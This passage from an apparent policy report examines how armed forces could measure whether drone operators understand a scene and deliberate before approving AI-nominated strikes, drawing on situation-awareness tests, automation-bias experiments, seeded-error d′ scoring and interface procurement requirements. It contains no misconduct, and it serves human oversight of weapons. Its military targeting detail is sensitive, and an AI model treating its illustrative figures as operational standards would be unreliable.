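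Suppose one operator rates her understanding at 6, the demand on her attention at 6 and her supply of attention at 4. Her score is 6 − (6 − 4) = 4. A second operator, after a quiet shift, gives ratings of 4, 2 and 5, so her score is 4 − (2 − 5) = 7. The second operator scores much higher even though she rated her understanding lower. Calculating these scores doesn't involve comparing either operator's beliefs with the scene.

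Most studies that used both SART and objective questions found no significant correlation between them, according to Moens and colleagues. SART ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload instead. People who did well at a task also tend to rate their awareness favourably, even if they understood little. Another questionnaire, QUASA, asks people factual questions and how sure they are of each answer. In one study, people with higher SART ratings were more confident in their QUASA answers, but those answers were less accurate.

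For a strike, an operator's confidence is misleading on its own, because an investigator most needs to find the operator who is confident but mistaken. Confidence is still worth recording beside a factual answer, because an operator who is wrong but unsure may ask for another look, whereas one who is wrong and certain will probably approve the strike.

### Eye tracking and signals from the body

An eye tracker records where a person looks, in what order and for how long. The researcher marks areas of interest on the display, such as the lorry, the verge and the abort control, and measures how often and for how long the operator looks at each one. Researchers can use the method throughout a task without asking the operator questions.

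Eye tracking mainly measures perception. An operator can look straight at a red crescent on a tarpaulin without taking it in. *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, a study of eye tracking in a simulated medical procedure, adds that gaze data leave out whatever people hear. An operator might learn only from the radio that refugees have turned onto the road. Variable light makes the data less reliable outside the laboratory, and glasses can make the equipment uncomfortable.

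Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed physiological signals in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* because it was unclear which were related to awareness. The evidence that Moens and colleagues collected is mixed. In one review, four of the ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it found a significant correlation. Heart rate rose with SAGAT scores in two studies out of three, but it also changes with workload. Three studies recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp, and all found that it correlated with scores on factual questions, which is promising but based on very few studies.

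Newer experiments try to measure the levels of situation awareness separately. In *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* (2026), participants watched several objects moving on a screen. The researchers tested perception by asking them to indicate where the objects had ended up, and tested comprehension and projection in separate phases. Recognising that a group of people are mourners rather than fighters is a very different kind of comprehension, and the same brain signals may not reveal it.

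### The 2021 comparison and its critics

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, reviewed 243 studies to compare SAGAT and SPAM. One measure was sensitivity, defined as the percentage of studies in which a test detected a difference the researchers had reason to expect, such as one between a good display and a poor one. Sensitivity was 94 per cent for SAGAT and 64 per cent for SPAM.

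The 94 per cent figure covers only the 64 SAGAT studies that followed the prescribed procedure. For all 152 studies, Moens and colleagues give a figure of 85.5 per cent. In some of the studies that did not follow the procedure, researchers asked questions only at the end of a trial, merged all the answers into one score, or froze the exercise only once or twice. An armed force that does the same cannot claim the higher figure.

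Sensitivity in Endsley's sense means that a test usually shows one group, or one display, doing better than another. The test could still misclassify many individuals in both groups, so 94 per cent is not the chance of detecting a confused operator.

Endsley also found SPAM more disruptive than SAGAT, although SPAM looks less intrusive. Its questions harmed performance or increased workload in six of 15 studies, whereas none of 11 studies found such an effect for SAGAT. This may be because people have to answer SPAM's questions while they work.

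The dispute is mainly about whether the scores predict performance. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) criticised Endsley's paper two months before the journal issue containing it came out. Endsley had counted a paper in a test's favour if at least one of its correlations with performance was statistically significant. To estimate the strength of the link, she then averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so. She reasoned, plausibly, that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. A pilot's knowledge of nearby aircraft, for example, need not affect how smoothly she lands. But Endsley used the results to decide which correlations were relevant, which guarantees an inflated average.

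A calculation in the critique shows how lenient the counting rule is. Suppose the true correlation is 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A study with 24 participants then has a 41 per cent chance of finding a significant result in any one comparison. If it makes three comparisons, the chance that at least one is significant is

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79.

Under the "at least one" rule, a paper is more likely to count as a success if it contains more comparisons. When Bakdash and colleagues used all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, the average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29. They did not recalculate the sensitivity figures, but noted that these use the same rule.

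Both sides have some stake, since Endsley invented SAGAT and most of her critics work for the US Army Research Laboratory, which studies the same problem. Moens and colleagues considered the critique and still recommend SAGAT as the best method available. They acknowledge that all the evidence they found for its validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, although those reviews summarise more than 200 studies by many researchers. The recommendation seems sound for comparing two versions of an operator's screen, but there is much less support for using a SAGAT score to certify an individual.

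### Understanding the screen and understanding the world

In a simulator, the examiner knows the true situation because the computer generated it. An operator in a real attack sees only what the sensors and software show. The video may lag, trees may hide a person, the software may mislabel what it detects, or the enemy may have parked a decoy. The operator can then answer every question about the display correctly and still misunderstand the situation.

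Suppose that two people are sitting on the lorry's load. This invented case has four possible outcomes:

| Image on the screen | Operator's answer | Marked against the screen | Marked against the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, people visible | "Two people" | Right | Right |
| Live, people visible | "Nobody" | Wrong | Wrong |
| A minute old, from before they climbed on | "Nobody" | Right | Wrong |
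| A minute old, from before they climbed on | "I can't tell, the picture is old" | Wrong | Incomplete, but the only sound answer |

Scoring the operator's answers against both the screen and the actual situation lets an examiner distinguish a failure of attention from a failure of equipment, which need different remedies. Scoring against the screen alone tests only whether the operator can read a display, while scoring against the actual situation alone blames the operator for a stale image. The last row also shows why the form should accept answers other than a number, since otherwise the most careful operator loses a point.

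Some questions should therefore be about the display, such as how old the image is, which part of the road the camera cannot see, and what the software used to label a lorry as military. An operator who can answer these knows where her understanding of the situation might be wrong, which is part of knowing the weapon's state.

People can also misunderstand a situation when their equipment shows it correctly. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending, although the ship's own system showed it climbing.

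### What can replace freeze questions in combat

An examiner cannot freeze a real attack. If the examiner hid the operator's displays for five minutes, as in the flight-simulator experiment, a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover more than four kilometres while the operator could not see whether to refuse the strike. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* notes that such interruptions are a problem even on ordinary roads.

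An examiner can question operators during the task, but the questions interfere with it. In the fictional case of the lorry, trained operators needed about 25 seconds of the 40-second decision window for their checks, so three five-second questions would use up the remaining time. The questions would also draw the operator's attention to particular facts and so change the decision that the examiner wants to observe. Armed forces therefore need evidence that operators produce in the course of doing the task.

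**Read-backs.** Soldiers already check each other's understanding by having people restate things in their own words. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe two such practices. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates state back the mission, the commander's intent and their own tasks so the commander can correct misunderstandings. In a back-briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out the mission, including its risks and timings. Both happen before the action and test whether people understood an order.

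Madison and colleagues cite the 2003 battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq as an example of failure. Units relied on radio without face-to-face briefings and misunderstood each other, and an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit by mistake. One battle is not enough to show that a briefing would have prevented the attack, but it illustrates how differently people on the same side can understand a situation.

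A shorter version could work just before a strike. The operator describes the scene in one or two sentences, and a second person compares the description with the images. "Military lorry, nobody near, clear to strike" is poor evidence of understanding, because the operator could have read it off the label. "Soldiers loaded long crates at the depot, nobody on the load, light on in the farmhouse to the north" contains facts that she had to find for herself. This description takes less than ten seconds to say, so it fits into the 40-second window but would not fit into a five-second one.

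If the speaker and listener watch the same stale video, the read-back only confirms what was on the screen. A listener with a different source, such as another drone's camera or a ground unit's radio reports, can catch mistakes about the actual situation as well. Read-backs also become routine, and people can then recite them without looking. To measure how often read-backs catch mistakes, a unit would have to plant false beliefs in an exercise and count how many the listener corrects.

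**Stated reasons.** Before approving the strike, the operator can also say or type why she considers the target lawful. An investigator can later check whether the facts she gave were true, whether they had already appeared on the screen, and whether they bear on the lawfulness of the attack. A reason such as "Score 91" fails the last check. A specific and correct reason is good evidence of what she perceived and fair evidence that she grasped its meaning, but it does not show what she overlooked. Asking her to name one fact that would make her cancel the strike helps, because she then has to think about what could change.

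Eye tracking is better at disproving awareness than at proving it. If the records show that the operator never looked at the camera view with the two people in it, she did not see them there, though someone may have told her about them. If she looked at it for three seconds, an investigator knows only that she could have seen them. An armed force would also have to calibrate the equipment for each operator and allow for changing light in a vehicle or tent.

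A debriefing interview after the strike can cover all three levels, and the interviewer can follow up a vague answer. But by then operators have often learned how the attack ended. Success has been found to inflate self-ratings, and it may well distort memory in a similar way. An operator who hears that the lorry was full of shells may sincerely remember having been sure. Interviewers should therefore question her before she learns the result, and ask for facts instead of ratings. They should show her the recording only afterwards, because otherwise she may describe the recording instead of what she remembers.

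Hindsight affects investigators as well. Moens and colleagues repeat a warning that accident reports can misuse the concept by accusing people of having "lost situation awareness". The phrase may mean only that the operator did not know something the investigators know now. To be useful, a finding has to include the fact she did not know, when it became available to her, and where she could have seen or heard it.

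A trained observer can also rate what a crew does as it works, such as whether its members ask for missing information. Moens and colleagues report that such ratings correlated with SAGAT scores in a study of only 14 infantry participants. In medicine, where these scales are used most, observers tend to agree less about awareness than about skills they can see directly, such as communication.

If the decision depended on what the commander knew, any of these methods has to cover the commander too. Researchers distinguish a team's combined awareness from the part its members share. Two people who give identical answers may both be wrong.

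### From a training score to a later attack

Research on awareness and performance gives limited support to a state's argument that its operators understand what they see because they scored well in training. A meta-analysis by Bakdash (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance. This means that about 7 per cent of the variation in performance (the square of 0.26) is associated with variation in awareness. If both scores follow a bell curve, an operator in the top half for awareness has about a 58 per cent chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

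Results also varied widely around the average, and the plausible range for a single result ran from −0.15 to 0.60, or from slightly worse than a coin toss to about 70 per cent. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which drew on 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association. Awareness helps on the whole, but only testing can show whether the link is strong for a particular weapon and crew.

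Results can be a badly misleading measure of an operator's understanding when a machine does part of the work. *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (Cody, Roundtree and Adams, 2020) describes a study of people who supervised several groups of robots, each group choosing the best of a number of sites. When the robots used an improved decision rule, the teams were 25 per cent more accurate on difficult choices, although the operators intervened less. An examiner who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the operators understood the situation better.

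A state needs to know whether someone who understood the scene in an exercise will understand another scene months later. That depends partly on the test's reliability, meaning how consistent its results are for the same person, and there is little evidence on this. In a study of nursing students, a standard index of how strongly the answers to different questions in a SAGAT test correlate ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers commonly want at least 0.70. Good questions can still produce a low value, since a person can know a lot about the road and little about the weapon, but a low value makes the total score from one exercise a weak basis for predicting the next.

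Most of the studies took place in simulators, where participants knew that nobody would die. In combat, the enemy will also try to deceive the operator. A training score is stronger evidence if the exercise was recent and used the same software, a similar workload and scenes with misleading displays. Even then, an investigator needs evidence from the attack itself, such as a read-back that matches the images.

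Poor simulator scores are more informative than good ones. If trained operators regularly fail to notice people on a lorry in a quiet simulator, a state would need further evidence to claim that they would notice people on one at night while watching two munitions.

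## Telling a deliberate decision from automatic approval

An operator may know what is on the road and still approve a strike only because the software proposed it. Psychologists study this kind of approval by giving people advice from a machine, some of it deliberately wrong, and counting how often they follow the wrong advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no alert appeared. People make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's output although it is more reliable than their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues count the Vincennes shootdown as a case of aversion because, on their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output.

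The rate at which an operator agrees with the software does not show whether she relies on it too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Measuring either one therefore requires knowing which advice was correct. An operator who agrees with 98 per cent of nominations may be judging every one correctly, if 98 per cent of them are right, or she may be agreeing without judging them.

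### Experiments on following a machine's advice

The engineer Mary Cummings worked on this problem during the design of the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that US Navy operators could redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 engineering students to choose which missile to send to a newly discovered target. Each student decided twice, once from a printed table of missiles, targets and deadlines, and once from a similar table with symbols showing how an algorithm ranked the candidate missiles. For half the students, the top-ranked missile was the wrong choice because of intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account.

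The recommendations made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate. When the recommendation was wrong, more of them answered wrongly, although they had the information they needed to reject it. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the recommendations might bias users and removed them from the next prototype. The software would still list the missiles that could reach the target, which are tedious for a person to work out, but would not rank them.

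Time pressure makes people turn to such aids more. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, analyses data from 16 people in a later experiment from Cummings's laboratory. They had five minutes to match missiles to missions, and could do this by hand or let software fill in a workable but usually imperfect plan. In one scenario, new orders reversed the missions' priorities with 90 seconds left, and the odds of using the software were about twice as high as in the calmer scenario. Using the software was not necessarily a mistake, since the best result under pressure came from a participant who let it make a plan and then improved the plan by reassigning two missiles.

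*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much stronger deference. In each of 12 trials in a simulated drone campaign, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, and every image carried a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, and the participant could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

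When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 people, and in 67.3 per cent of cases in an online experiment with 423. When it agreed, they almost never changed their answer. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent before the advice to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance.

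These figures come from people who had no way to check the advice. Once the symbol had gone, nothing in the image indicated the right answer, so participants had only a weak memory and the robot's opinion. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, which gave them a reason to switch. Holbrook and colleagues say they meant to create a sense of grave stakes, not to model how armed forces identify targets. They had no comparison group with a human adviser, so some of the deference may be to a second opinion from any source.

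*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten real ones, with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to look. They then received advice that was right or wrong at random, from an adviser described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. Participants changed their answers most often after advice from the human described as well tested, but among advisers still in testing they preferred the AI.

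The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as the overconfidence of people who know a little. But some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always an error. The figures measure how readily people switched after AI advice rather than how well they judged it.

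### Cadets, soldiers and radiologists

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft test in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. These figures include rounds with correct advice, where this error was impossible. In a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

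The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). In the public sample, the two rates were nearly the same.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion is much more common than bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably inflated. If about half of the advice was correct, people would have had to reject nine out of ten correct recommendations to reach 45 per cent of all rounds. The count seems to include rounds in which the advice matched a person's first answer, so there was nothing to change. The paper describes a filter for rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but its total of 516 cadet rounds is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524).

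The lower rate of bias among cadets is better supported, though its cause is unclear. West Point selects its students as well as training them, and the public answered the questions in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The public sample also got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets got 77 per cent right. The model adjusts for practice scores, but people who cannot do a task have little basis for rejecting advice about it.

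The largest study of military personnel found them reluctant to trust targeting software. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The difference was greatest where many civilians might die, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

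The result counts against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. But it does not show that they judged the nominations well, because a commander who is equally suspicious of every nomination refuses good ones along with bad ones. The added detail may have helped participants recognise sound nominations, or it may have made all nominations more persuasive.

Professional skill does not remove the bias either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists, who could read the images without help, rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced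 radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

These results conflict partly because the researchers compared different things. The Israeli study compared a machine with a human source, whereas the mammogram study compared ratings made after correct suggestions with ratings made after wrong ones. A person can trust machines less than colleagues and still miss most of the machine's mistakes. For checking a strike, it hardly matters whether the operator deferred to software or to an analyst, because either way she did not make the judgement herself.

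The conditions also differed. The cadets, who made their own judgment before seeing any advice and could check the advice, rarely followed it when it was wrong. Holbrook's participants also judged first but could not check the advice, and they usually deferred to it. The radiologists had just seen the software get ten cases right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 300 good nominations in a row may therefore be at greater risk than someone using the software for the first time in an experiment.

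*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a broader review that found under-reliance on AI more often than over-reliance, with large differences between settings. So both states and their critics have to look at the particular crew before concluding that its members are sceptical of the system or that they approve automatically.

### Times, clicks and stated reasons

*AI, Take the Wheel* points out that most controlled studies record whether people accept advice, not how they decide. An investigator has the same problem, because the obvious signs of thought are poor evidence of how a commander decided.

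Decision time is weak evidence of whether a decision was deliberate, unless it was too short for anyone to have looked. In the Tomahawk experiment, the students took about as long over wrong recommendations as over correct ones, so their decision times would not have revealed when the advice misled them. A long look can even be a symptom of bias. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a test in which researchers shuffled a computer's ranked list of possible fingerprint matches before giving it to examiners, who spent more time on whichever print was at the top. The approval times of about 20 seconds that journalists reported from Gaza do not by themselves show what the officers had checked beforehand.

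An operator's decision times are more informative when an examiner compares them with each other. If the operator takes nine seconds over both an empty desert track and a crowded crossroads, the scene is probably not influencing her much. The examiner needs to compare many decisions, because a single quick approval may have an innocent explanation.

Like eye-tracking data, a log of the views an operator opened can show what she never saw but not what she thought about. Boussemart and colleagues logged every click and hover, and found that three sequences of actions, such as browsing, evaluating and then selecting a missile, made up about 85 per cent of what participants did. These sequences did not change detectably when the orders changed, yet several participants said afterwards that they had been under too much pressure to think straight. With only 16 participants, the researchers could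 have missed a modest change, but the results show that people can perform the steps of a careful search when they are not thinking clearly.

Stated reasons have a similar weakness, because a person can find a reason for an answer after hearing it and not notice that the answer came first. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study, 62 military cadets worked through ethical decisions with advice from a robot or a human. None of those advised by the robot said they had followed it blindly. When they agreed with it, they gave a reason of their own, such as that fewer people would die. Some had surely reasoned this way before the robot spoke, but others may have found their reason afterward.

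An operator's confidence is poor evidence that she made a deliberate decision. Holbrook's participants became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was random. If an operator tells an investigator "the software and I both thought it was military," those are two independent opinions only if she formed hers before seeing the software's label.

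An examiner can test whether an operator's stated reason affects her decisions by giving her a case where that reason is false. For example, if she usually approves strikes on lorries with the reason "soldiers loaded crates", the examiner can show her a lorry that nobody loaded. If she approves the strike and gives the same reason, she is repeating a stock phrase, but if she refuses because she saw no loading, the reason affected her choice.

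### Seeded errors and the d′ score

Examiners can apply the counterfactual test by placing deliberately wrong nominations, called seeded errors, in an exercise. The 12 wrong mammogram suggestions were, in effect, seeded errors.

The score has to count two things, the wrong nominations an operator refuses and the correct ones she refuses. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of work on radar, combines them. It assumes that every nomination gives the operator some impression of how suspicious it looks. Wrong nominations look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and she refuses whatever passes her personal threshold. A cautious operator has a low threshold and refuses more of both kinds. Her ability to tell them apart is the distance between the averages of the two groups, which psychologists call d′ ("d-prime"):

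d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of wrong nominations she refuses, and F is the share of correct ones she refuses. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

In this invented example, two operators each see 100 nominations, of which 20 are wrong, and each refuses 20.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
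|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations refused | 12 of 20, so H = 0.60 | 4 of 20, so H = 0.20 |
| Correct nominations refused | 8 of 80, so F = 0.10 | 16 of 80, so F = 0.20 |
| z(H) | 0.25 | −0.84 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −0.84 |
| d′ | about 1.5 | 0 |

Operators A and B both refuse 20 per cent of nominations, but only A distinguishes wrong nominations from correct ones. B could have got the same result by refusing every fifth nomination without looking at the screen. If a state reported only its operators' refusal rates, A and B would look equally careful.

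A score of 1.5 does not prove that A is competent, since A approved eight of the 20 wrong nominations. The armed force has to decide which values of H and F it will accept, and for strikes near civilians a low H is far more serious than a high F. The scores are also uncertain because the test included only 20 wrong nominations. A's true d′ could be anywhere between roughly 0.9 and 2.2, and B's between −0.7 and 0.7. The test can tell A and B apart, but it could not reliably rank A against an operator who scored 1.2.

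In combat, wrong nominations may be much rarer than in the test. If A kept the same rates over 1,000 nominations of which 50 were wrong, she would refuse 30 of the wrong ones, approve the other 20, and refuse 95 correct ones. About three-quarters of her refusals would be mistakes, and a commander in a hurry might tell her to stop objecting. She might well catch fewer wrong nominations in practice, because people who rarely find an error tend to stop looking for one.

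The conditions for a fair counterfactual test apply to seeded errors too: the operator must be able to see the clue, the software's score must not reveal it, and the right decision in some cases must depend on civilian harm. Examiners should score the cases about harm separately, because a high d′ on doubtful identity is weak evidence of how the same operator weighs harm.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats with automatic cues, in which tired participants were more confident about their false alarms. Examiners who seed errors only in the first hour of a shift would miss this effect.

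Seeding errors into live operations would produce the most realistic evidence, but an error the commander missed could kill somebody. The weapon would have to be physically or electronically unable to act on the false nomination, and that safeguard would need testing. The false case also takes up attention that a real case might need. Exercises with the real software and disconnected weapons avoid both problems but are less realistic.

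### When operators know what counts

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Every sign of deliberation is vulnerable to this, because an operator can also produce it without thinking.

A rule that locks the approve button for 15 seconds would end four-second approvals and improve the average time in a report. But an operator who used to approve after four seconds could look away for the other eleven and then press the button. Approvals bunched just after the button unlocks could be a sign of this, but a colleague who spent the 15 seconds checking and was then ready to approve might have the same times. Holbrook's experiments illustrate the limit of extra time. Participants could view the image for as long as they wanted but still gave way to a robot that answered at random, because looking longer could not tell them anything new. To find out whether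 a delay helps, an armed force would have to compare the share of seeded errors that operators refuse with and without it.

A minimum refusal rate is worse, because operators who cannot tell good nominations from bad ones can meet a quota of 20 per cent by refusing at random, as B in effect did. Random refusals lose targets without improving protection. If inspectors require written reasons, someone will circulate a standard paragraph that passes. Neither response requires bad faith, because people under pressure do what their superiors check. A unit that is also praised for the number of strikes it completes has a strong incentive to meet the requirement quickly.

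The d′ score is harder to inflate because blind approval and blind refusal both lower it, but operators can learn the test instead of the task. They may recognise seeded cases by reused video, exercise call signs or timing just after an inspector arrives. Crews also talk to each other, and after a few months everyone may know that the bus at the bridge is a false target. An operator can then score very highly on the seeded cases but miss an unfamiliar error. Using new cases written by people outside the unit and presenting them at unannounced times helps prevent this. Comparing results on new and old cases also helps, since a large gap suggests that crews have memorised the old ones.

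How the armed force uses the scores also matters. If one missed error can end a career, crews have a strong reason to find out when a test is coming, and their commander has a reason to warn them. Using most results to correct training and screens, and saving penalties for plain neglect, would keep the scores more reliable, though an outsider may see this as leniency.

### What reduces automation bias

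Training is the usual recommendation, and the evidence for it is encouraging but indirect. The cadets did better than the public, but their knowledge of AI and experience with it did not predict who followed wrong advice in the statistical model, so it is hard to say which part of a West Point education helped, if any did. Experience reduced the radiologists' errors, but even very experienced ones were wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits among other cases in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* and concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends qualification standards for how well users understand a system. An introductory course may not be enough if Horowitz and Kahn are right that a little knowledge makes people more willing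 to follow the machine. Practice in catching the particular system's errors seems more promising because it gives operators a realistic idea of how the software fails.

Reminding people that they are responsible appears to do little by itself. Holbrook's robot told participants that it could be wrong and that the final decision was theirs, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Most still reversed their judgement when the robot disagreed. But they did not have to explain their choices to anyone afterwards, and an operator who expects a superior to go through the images with her may prepare more carefully. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) treats accountability as something that designers of military interfaces have to consider, which makes them partly responsible for it. An operator can hardly answer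 for a decision if the display gave her a recommendation without showing the grounds for it.

A more promising approach is to have the operator make her own judgment before she sees the machine's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a version of this on 122 questions the AI was unsure about. Showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy when the model was right but not meaningfully when it was wrong, which the researchers interpret as over-reliance. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. For a strike, the operator might first report what the lorry is carrying and who is near it, and only then see the machine's label and score.

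Judging before seeing the machine's answer does not guarantee a better decision, since Holbrook's participants abandoned their own correct answers. The evidence from the cadets suggests that it works better if people can later check who was right. Even when the decision is no better, the record contains an opinion that the machine could not have influenced. An investigator can see whether the operator changed her mind, what she saw before doing so, and whether her changes made her more or less accurate over many cases.

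A separate judgement takes time, which a 40-second decision window may not allow. Nomination also reveals much of the machine's answer, since the operator is looking at this lorry because the software picked it out. To make her first judgement fully independent, the system would have to mix in vehicles that the software had not picked, which would add to her workload.

Designers can also leave out the recommendation, as Cummings and Guerlain did. They cite an experiment on aircraft icing in which pilots with an aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was accurate and worse when it was wrong. The experimenters advised using displays that present information without recommending an action, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Leaving out the recommendation suits choosing among missiles better than searching for targets, because software that scans hours of video has to flag possible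 targets.

Explanations are less certain to help. More detail made the Israeli participants as willing to act on the software's information as on a human officer's. However, Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. They report that the most effective designs get people to verify the output themselves. An armed force that adds an explanation to its screen can test it by deliberately including some wrong nominations. If the explanation leads operators to approve more of both the correct and the wrong nominations, it has only made the software more persuasive.

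## Designing the decision point and testing it before fielding

Years before an operator uses a weapon, engineers and procurement officials make choices that limit what she can see, decide and stop. If the display doesn't show the age of an image, training cannot teach her to notice that the image is old. A state that wants to prove the four claims about a strike therefore has to design the weapon so that the claims can be true, and then test how often they are true.

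The ICRC says an operator supervising an autonomous system needs situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening, such as a radio link. These match the claims of understanding, opportunity and effect. The ICRC does not list deliberation, perhaps because designers can only encourage it, for example with a screen that gives the operator reasons to weigh.

In a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, advise armed forces to write requirements that they can test and put into a contract before they invite bids, because it may be hard to add safeguards later. "Support human judgement" would be a useless contract term, since neither side could tell when the supplier had met it. For the fictional munition above the supply road, usable terms might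 look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Claim | Requirement | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The screen shows the age of every image, what the cameras cannot see, and whether the munition is armed | Operators answer questions about the scene, including some with stale images |
| Opportunity | Trained operators finish their checks in time in at least 95 per cent of cases | Timed trials with a realistic workload |
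| Deliberation | Operators refuse wrong nominations at an agreed rate without refusing too many correct ones | Seeded errors |
| Effect | The munition strikes only after approval and turns away within 3 seconds of a stop command | Aborts at different moments, over good and poor radio links |

### What the screen has to show

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), takes three properties of a controllable machine from robotics research. Observability means that the operator can see what the machine is doing, such as which lorry the munition is tracking and whether it lost the lorry under the trees. Predictability means that she understands how it behaves, for instance whether it will switch to another vehicle if it loses the first. Directability means that she can change what it does. Puscas also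 reports a recommendation that displays should show the automation's current mode and its limits, and help the operator when she has to take over.

US policy has long contained rules of this kind. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required interfaces to be "readily understandable to trained operators", to give traceable feedback on the system's status, and to provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An engineer can check the last two requirements on a workbench, but only a trial with operators can show whether they readily understand the interface.

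*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a small Dutch trial in which eight soldiers on a treadmill searched a virtual town for victims of an explosion alongside a dog-shaped robot. Several soldiers said that control mattered to them but should not mean approving many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when they could not see the robot and did not know what it was doing. In response, the researchers added requirements to limit communication and to show the robot's location and activity. The robot was unarmed, and the soldiers gave opinions instead of making decisions that could be marked right or wrong, so the trial is better evidence about what information to display than about whether displaying it improves decisions.

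Puscas reports that many specialists think a simplified display only hides a system's complexity from its users. A demand for a clear display can easily lead to this kind of simplification. A green frame around the lorry, for example, is easy to read but conceals every reason for doubt. Simplifying the operator's other work is safer. In studies of reconnaissance drones, operators wanted to "fly the camera", so designers concentrated on interfaces that removed direct control of the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. The operator viewing the lorry likewise needs a way to ask for a view of the load without steering the munition.

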